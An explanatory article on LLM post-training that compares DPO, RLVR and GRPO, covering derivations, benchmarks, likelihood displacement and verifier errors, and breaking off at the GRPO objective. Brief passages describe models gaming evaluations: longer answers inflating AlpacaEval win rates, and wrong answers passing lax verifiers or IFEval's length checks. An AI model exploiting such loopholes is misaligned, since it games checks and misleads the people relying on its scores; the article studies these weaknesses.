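# Direct preference optimisation compared with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and group relative policy optimisation

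## What do these three names refer to, and where do they sit in training?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are techniques that developers apply after a large language model has learned to imitate text, to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. DPO is a loss function, a formula whose value training reduces, and it works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. GRPO is an algorithm that turns rewards from any source into changes to the model. A single training run can use two of these techniques at once, commonly RLVR with GRPO, although comparisons often present the three as rivals.

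### From pretraining to the later stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but doesn't consistently answer questions. Developers train it to do so through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token.

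Imitating the training data is not enough to make a model answer well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers about it. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common bugs but write like the rare good programmer in its training data. SFT on better examples helps, but its loss only raises the probability of the example answer and has no term for answers the developer wants to avoid. Expert examples are also costly, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

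The older remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as its standard form. After SFT, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer a numerical score, to match their preferences. Developers usually assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model in small, limited steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO normally trains one more network, a value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. Running all these models takes a lot of computing time. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried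 PPO and DPO on preference data for *Tülu 3*, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, though the team had not tuned it much.

Tülu 3 also set the order in which many later reports describe training: SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the team used about 939,000 prompts for SFT, 271,000 preference pairs for DPO and 30,000 prompts with checkable answers for RLVR. Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR in November 2024, but the idea is older. Lambert and colleagues call their method a simplified form of existing approaches, and other researchers had already rewarded models for matching the right answer in mathematics. Tülu 3 applied the method to a wider set of tasks, including instructions about format, and made it part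 of training a general assistant. Lambert and Timbers report that in several recipes from 2026, developers train a group of specialist models and then merge their skills into one model, but each specialist still goes through SFT and reinforcement learning.

### One objective, with parts that can vary

In reinforcement learning terms, the model in training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*. A rollout is an answer sampled from the policy during training. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually from the start of the stage, against which developers measure how far the policy has moved. The older route and its successors share one objective:

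$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward *r* of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

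RLVR specifies the reward *r*. In Tülu 3, a program called a verifier checked each answer and gave a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, while the rest of the objective stayed the same. GRPO is a method for maximising the objective. It samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and scores each against the group's average, which removes the need for PPO's value model. DPO aims for the same maximum but rewrites the objective as a loss on existing preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

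The source of the signal and the optimiser are separate choices, so developers can combine them freely. The first published use of GRPO was with a learned reward model, to train a mathematics model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024. DPO can learn from pairs that a verifier has labelled. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built such pairs by sampling answers from five models and checking them against the constraints in the prompt. Every cell of the grid below has a real example.

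| Optimiser | Signal from a judge or learned reward model | Signal from a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Lambert and colleagues: GPT-4o rates the answers, and the ratings decide each pair | Pyatkin and colleagues: the chosen answer meets every constraint, the rejected one breaks at least one |
| PPO | InstructGPT: a reward model learned from human comparisons | Lambert and colleagues: programs check maths answers and format constraints |
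| GRPO | DeepSeek's 2024 maths model: a learned reward model scores each group | Pyatkin and colleagues: programs check the constraints for each group |

In practice, the columns overlap. DeepSeek trained its reward model on answers that a rule-based verifier had already marked right or wrong. Pyatkin and colleagues also tried a mixed reward, in which an answer that met its constraints received a bonus if a reward model scored it highly and a deduction if not.

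Developers also choose where the training answers come from. In offline training, they generate all the answers beforehand, while in online training the current policy generates new ones at every step. Semi-online training generates a fresh batch from time to time. DPO is usually offline and GRPO usually online, more because of habit and cost than necessity. Tülu 3's preference data includes 19,444 pairs that the team labels "on-policy" because one answer in each came from the SFT model, but the training was still offline because that model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Online training can also use slightly outdated answers. The Tülu 3 team always updated the policy on the second-latest batch of rollouts to keep its machines busy.

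Tülu 3's RLVR stage uses a different optimiser from its DPO stage, takes its training signal from a verifier instead of GPT-4o, and trains on fresh answers from the policy itself instead of a fixed collection, much of it from other models. A gain between the two stages therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

### How researchers count right answers

The usual score on a mathematics test is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the standard estimate. The researcher draws *n* samples, counts the *c* correct ones, and works out what share of all possible sets of *k* would contain a correct answer:

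$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 50 of 200 sampled answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95, so a model can look weak on the first measure and strong on the second. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that GPT-5 averaged 69% on contest problems of a fairly high difficulty grade but solved each one at least once in four attempts. The set had only four problems, so the result is useful mainly as an illustration of the measure.

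The two numbers can even move in opposite directions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, kept fine-tuning a model on the same problems for 100 passes. Its success with one guess rose almost steadily, while its success with 100 guesses fell sharply after the first few passes, because the answers had become too alike. (The "verifiers" of that title are learned models that estimate whether a solution is correct. In the RLVR literature the word usually means a program.)

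### The mathematics benchmarks

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with that paper, has about 8,500 word problems at primary or early secondary school level, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the problem is to find how many each person gets. The answer is 6, and to check a response, a program only has to find its final number and compare it with the correct one.

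MATH is a harder dataset of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered and graded from 1 to 5 in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair. The model puts its final answer in a box, and the checker accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

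AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour exam of 15 questions for strong school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives a worked solution to the first problem of 2025, which asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. These numerals equal *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, so *b* + 7 must divide 9*b* + 7 and therefore 56. Only bases 21 and 49 work, and their sum is 70. The two exams each year have only 30 questions in total, so one question changes a year's score by more than three percentage points.

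The strongest models of 2026 have almost no room left to improve on all three tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard in April 2026 with 98.13%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. MATH's highest difficulty level includes AIME problems, so it can hardly leave more room for improvement. On GSM8K, Tülu 3's largest version had already reached 95.5%, and the test's creators estimate that up to 2% of its problems are faulty. The benchmarks still separate small open models, which supply most of the evidence on DPO and RLVR, but these models may have seen the problems before too. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) points out that older exams such as AIME 2024 are widely available online, which makes it difficult to tell reasoning from memory.

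### Following instructions and being helpful

"Instruction following" covers two abilities that researchers measure differently. Precise instruction following means obeying constraints that code can check, such as a word limit. General helpfulness means giving an answer that a person would find useful, which code can't verify.

IFEval is the standard test of how well models follow precise instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents its 541 prompts, which are written around 25 types of constraint. In one prompt, the model must give the name of whoever built the first artificial ice rink, with the location and year, in fewer than 487 words. Only the word limit counts towards the score, so a false answer of the right length would pass. Scores also depend on the counting rule, so results from different papers are comparable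 only when they use the same one. Under the strict rule, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. A loose rule, which ignores things like stray bold marks or an opening pleasantry, raised the second figure to 79.3%.

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, and Pyatkin and colleagues argued that most had overfitted to its 25 constraint types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. Leading models of that year, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%, which left far more room for improvement than on IFEval, though newer models probably score higher.

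Many DPO papers measure helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests, such as one for famous actors who began on Broadway. A strong language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer, and the score is the share of comparisons won. A model can raise its score just by writing longer answers, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a statistical model of the judge's choices and estimating what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Because the score is relative to one reference model and one judge, the highest possible score doesn't mean that every answer is correct, as it would on a maths test.

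Programs cannot check every explicit instruction. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses programs to score IFEval and IFBench but GPT-4o-mini to score FollowBench, whose constraints extend to style and situation. Meeting a constraint can also conflict with serving the underlying request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. The more closely an answer follows that rule, the worse the recipe is likely to be. After they trained models with verifiers for constraints alone, more answers met the constraints, but GPT-4.1 rated the answers lower than before on how well they served the underlying request.

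## How does direct preference optimisation learn from pairs of answers?

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss by first solving the KL-penalised objective for the best possible policy. They then use the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy, and put this expression into a standard model of how people choose between two answers. For each pair, training then needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model each assign to the chosen answer and to the rejected one.

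### From the reward to the loss

Suppose the developer already knows the reward *r*, and the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(*r*/β). The expression then equals the KL divergence between π and a new distribution π\*, minus a constant, where

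$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the optimal policy. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the optimal policy makes that answer about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and about 1.2 times as likely when β is 1.

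Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. The next step removes it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for the assumption that preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to answer *y<sub>l</sub>* as

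$$p(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both rewards and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown optimum π\* with the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

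$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of the stage. Their difference is the margin. The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent in this form. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so they give the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

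The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data determine the reward of every answer. A real dataset usually has only two answers per prompt, so it doesn't determine the rewards of almost all the other answers the model could write.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

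$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the second bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The σ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward and shrinks as the chosen answer's margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs the policy still gets wrong.

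This example uses β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments. Log-probabilities are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. If the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 nats higher than under the reference model and the rejected answer's is 3 nats lower, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The loss is then −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47, and the weight is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. The table compares this pair with three others.

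| Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 nats | +2 nats | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +2 nats | −3 nats | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −4 nats | −9 nats | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The weight falls slowly as the gap between the two changes grows. At this β, the gap must reach about 29 nats before the weight drops to 0.05, and the weight never reaches zero. Some weighting of this kind still seems necessary. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without a weight, and the resulting model degenerated. One of its summaries of a forum post consisted largely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

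### When the chosen answer loses probability too

In the last row of the table, the chosen answer has become about 55 times less likely than it was at the start. The loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on the gap, and the rejected answer has fallen further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

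Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

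A language model picks each token by comparing an internal vector, which represents the text so far, with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A DPO update on a pair of one-token answers moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the update can move the internal vector towards a token with a different or even opposite meaning.

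For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If *H*<sup>+</sup> and *H*<sup>−</sup> are the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is ⟨*H*<sup>+</sup>, *H*<sup>−</sup>⟩ − ‖*H*<sup>+</sup>‖². They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs at five levels of this score. The probability of the chosen answers fell further at higher scores, but it rose at low scores, as a developer would want.

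Pairs of maths solutions are especially prone to this problem. In the cookie problem from GSM8K, a correct solution might read "4 × 24 = 96 and 96 ÷ 16 = 6", and a wrong one "4 × 12 = 48 and 48 ÷ 16 = 3". The gradients for the tokens before the first difference cancel exactly, so the update gives the correct opening no support. Later, the solutions share tokens such as "÷ 16 =" in slightly different contexts. If the model represents those contexts similarly, lowering the wrong solution's probability works against raising the right one's. There are also few other good answers to which the lost probability can move, because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, whereas an everyday request has many acceptable answers.

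Counting shared tokens is nevertheless a poor way to find the pairs that cause displacement. Earlier researchers had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, as a warning sign. In tests by Razin and colleagues, edit distance didn't predict displacement, but the score based on internal vectors did. Those tests used general chat data, so they don't show how well edit distance works on maths.

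Displacement can also do damage outside maths. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Part of the problem comes from how the DPO loss is derived. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. They replace the KL penalty with another measure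 of distance that doesn't have this property. In their experiments, the resulting loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

A fall in the chosen answers' probability does not prove harm, however. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note that developers often build the reference model by training it to imitate the chosen answers. Those answers then look like typical samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from it. In their summarisation experiments, quality at first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and declined only past a certain point. Whether the fall is harmful therefore depends on which answers gain the lost probability, and the DPO loss does not measure that.

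### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The most direct remedy is to imitate the chosen answer at the same time. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its |*y<sub>w</sub>*| tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

With this term, the two pairs with equal losses in the table have different losses, because the loss increases when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Pang and colleagues tested the term on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-chat, setting α to 1. Plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, and DPO with the extra term reached 73.1% on the same pairs. The log-probability of chosen answers fell during plain DPO and rose with the extra term. Imitating the chosen answers first and then running plain DPO did not help (60.3%), so the term has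 to act during preference training. Razin and colleagues list DPO-Positive, another variant from 2024, among the losses with an added SFT term. In their refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the least similar 5% of pairs raised the refusal rate further.

Adding a loss term that supports the chosen answer doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, using a loss with such a term. The probability of chosen answers stayed nearly flat, and more than 96% of the growth in their margin over rejected answers came from making the rejected answers less likely. Across eight runs, accuracy at extracting fields from a filing barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. The sorting task required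 a bare label, and the preference data, most of it long prose, contained no examples of it. Yuan did not run the same training without the extra term, so the cause of the drop is unknown. One possible cause is the "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland described in earlier work, in which making rejected answers less likely concentrates probability on whichever token is already the most likely at each position.

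Length normalisation addresses a different weakness. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can produce large changes in the margin through many tiny shifts. The Tülu 3 team divided each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens before computing the margin:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

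Normalising for length makes the ratios much smaller, so β has to be larger, and the team used 5 instead of 0.1. If the chosen answer in the worked example had 100 tokens and the rejected one 50, the changes per token would be +0.02 and −0.06, and the margin would be 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. The loss still depends only on the difference between these changes, so normalising for length doesn't by itself stop the probabilities of both answers from falling.

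The evidence that length normalisation improves scores is also weak. On an early Tülu 3 checkpoint with an average score of 55.7, length-normalised DPO reached 57.3 and plain DPO 55.2. But the team tried plain DPO at only one setting, with three passes over the data, while the length-normalised run that scored 57.3 made a single pass. At the same learning rate and with three passes, the length-normalised version scored between 46.8 and 55.7 depending on β, so the settings affected the score far more than the choice between the two losses did.

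### Where the pairs come from

DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so anything that can rank them can provide the training data. The original experiments relied mainly on human labels, including comparisons of forum-post summaries and 170,000 dialogues with an assistant. Human labels are noisy when answers are close in quality. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from their DPO and PPO models, two people agreed on the better one only 65% of the time, compared with 87% when one of the models was clearly worse. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which helps explain why developers now use model judges for most of this labelling.

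For Tülu 3, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the team drew the rejected one at random from the rest. The choice of judge made little difference. With five different judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. But judges can miss plain errors. When the team checked more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained explicit constraints, only about 26,000 of the chosen answers met them. All four answers may have failed in some of the other cases, but such a pair still trains the model towards an answer that breaks a constraint.

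A verifier avoids this when answers can be checked automatically. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from the model itself, compared the final answers with the known result, and paired correct solutions with wrong ones, up to ten pairs per problem. If none of the samples was correct, they used the human-written solution from the dataset. They checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty steps could still be the preferred one in a pair.

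Developers can also generate the answers in a way that determines which one is preferred. To make pairs about constraints, the Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt and answer the new version, then used that answer as the rejected one for the original prompt. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model family from the same institute, uses delta learning, in which a strong model writes the chosen answer and a much weaker model writes the rejected one, without anyone labelling the individual pairs.

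### Why pairs go stale and longer training hurts

A stored pair records a mistake that some model made before training began. Once the policy stops making that mistake, it has little left to learn from the pair, but the pair's gradient weight stays above zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Meanwhile, the policy develops new habits and errors that don't appear in the old pairs.

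Pang and colleagues tested whether it helps to train on pairs generated by a more recent version of the model. After one round of training, their model scored 73.1% on GSM8K. Doubling the number of pairs from the original model raised this to 74.8%, whereas a second round with pairs from the updated model raised it to 78.0%. Two further rounds brought smaller gains, to 81.1% and then 81.6%. The second round also used the updated model as its reference, so the fresher pairs may not explain the whole difference. Online DPO takes the use of fresh pairs further.

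Prolonged training on old pairs can make a model worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell with distance from the reference model. It closely followed the curve *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are constants. Earlier researchers had found the same curve for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. When β was small and the policy could move far, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, and the smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once.

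Developers can't detect this decline from the training loss, so they have to test the model at intervals and stop when its scores drop. In the same experiments, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly had much relation to the quality of the summaries. The Olmo 3 team reports that early stopping is important in preference training. It makes one pass over the data and tunes the number of pairs along with the learning rate. In the Tülu 3 experiments, one pass gave an average score of 57.3 and three passes gave 53.4 at otherwise identical settings. When the Tülu 3 team expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining existing answers to the same prompts, the average score stayed about the same, while adding new prompts raised it.

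### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, usually testing them on their own choice of model and data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 versions, including plain DPO, in one codebase. Li used each version to train Qwen 2.5 Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, five times on pairs of answers that the model had generated for GSM8K's training problems. The table shows a selection of the results.

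| Version | Main change to the loss | Mean GSM8K score | Difference from plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | No reference model, SFT built into the loss | 53.9% | +4.1 |
| DPO-Positive | Extra support for the chosen answer | 53.6% | +3.9 |
| IPO | Squared loss with a target gap | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad, no pairs | 50.5% | +0.7 |
| Plain DPO | None | 49.8% | 0 |
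| SimPO | No reference model, average log-probability per token, required margin | 38.2% | −11.5 |

None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than plain DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. With so many comparisons, one is likely to look good by luck, so Li divided the usual 5% threshold by 19 and required a *p*-value below 0.0026. ORPO, at 0.013, and DPO-Positive, at 0.019, would have passed without this correction.

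Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and that changes to the loss improve scores by about one percentage point. The data don't support a figure that small. Plain DPO's scores alone had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so five runs per version could easily miss a real gain of two or three points. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical training losses in all five runs, apparently because a bug kept the data in the same order, so those runs were not independent. Every score comes from a single benchmark, which tests the same kind of problem as the training data.

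The SimPO result probably reflects Li's settings, β = 0.1 and a required margin of 0.5. SimPO multiplies β by the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. To reach the margin, the chosen answer's average would therefore have to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 nats, a probability ratio of nearly 150 per token. The Tülu 3 team, following earlier work, had used β values of 2 and 10, though SimPO still came last in their comparison. In Li's runs with a larger model, SimPO ranked first.

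A variant such as IPO can differ from DPO in principle and still score about the same. IPO's squared loss is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. The worked example has this gap, so IPO would stop pushing the answers apart there, while DPO would continue with a weight of 0.38. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found IPO less prone to decline during long training, an advantage that may not show in final scores after a short run.

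The two highest-scoring versions in Li's test both add a term that directly favours the chosen answer, as Pang and colleagues had recommended for maths. However, CPO, which also adds a supervised fine-tuning term, gained only 1.7 points. The pattern fits likelihood displacement, but more runs are needed to tell whether it is due to chance.

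## How do verifiable rewards and group relative policy optimisation change a model?

RLVR with GRPO makes a model more likely to write answers that pass an automatic check and less likely to write answers that fail it. Training repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
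3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In the cookie problem from GSM8K, the correct answer is 6. Suppose a weak model writes eight solutions and two of them end in 6. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct solutions score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to write solutions like the two correct ones. The reward doesn't show where the other six went wrong, or whether the reasoning in the correct ones was sound.

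### What verifiers check

A maths verifier finds the final answer in the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a known result. The verifier in *Olmo 3* uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra that can check whether two different-looking expressions are equal.

Developers write a function to check each type of format constraint. One function might count words, and another might search for a required phrase. The Olmo 3 team included up to five constraints in a prompt and gave a reward of 1 only if the answer met all of them. An answer that met four out of five therefore got the same reward as one that met none.

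A code verifier runs the model's program on test cases. The Olmo 3 team tried two scoring rules, one that rewards the share of tests passed and one that gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test. For several of its code datasets, the team generated a solution and a set of tests for each problem. It kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests that the solution failed.

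The same training run also included general chat, where a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1. This part used the same algorithm but isn't strictly RLVR.

### How verifiers make mistakes

Maths verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that at least 99% of the maths answers rule-based checkers accept are correct. But on average the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The problem is worse outside mathematics, where answers take more varied forms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), two widely used checkers recognised only 47% and 58% of correct answers in a more varied dataset.

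These errors often come from trivial differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs of equivalent answers that a checker may treat as different, such as "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", or the same interval written with "+∞" and with "∞". The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a parser that dropped exponents, reading *a*² as *a*. An error like that could also lead a checker to accept a wrong answer.

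False positives are rarer on maths, but they can be systematic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a checker that allows an error proportional to the size of the number, so it accepts any answer off by one when the correct result is 10,000 or more. This fault can't affect AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but it could affect other training problems.

Developers can avoid many parsing errors by rewriting problems to have whole-number answers. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a training set of 17,000 maths problems of this kind. If the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, a language model rewrote the problem to ask for *a* + *b* + *c*. The new answer is easy to check but slightly easier to get right by accident. If the correct answer to the original problem is (1 + √5)/2, the sum is 8, and a model that wrongly finds (2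 + √3)/3 also gets 8.

Code tests can pass a wrong program if none of them triggers its bug, and can fail a correct program if one of them expects the wrong output. When developers generate the tests and keep those that agree with a generated solution, as the Olmo 3 team did, an error in that solution can become the expected output. Functions that check format constraints have less to interpret, but a false answer that meets the constraint still passes, as on IFEval.

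### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, defines the quantity that training maximises. For a prompt *x* and a group of *G* answers, it is

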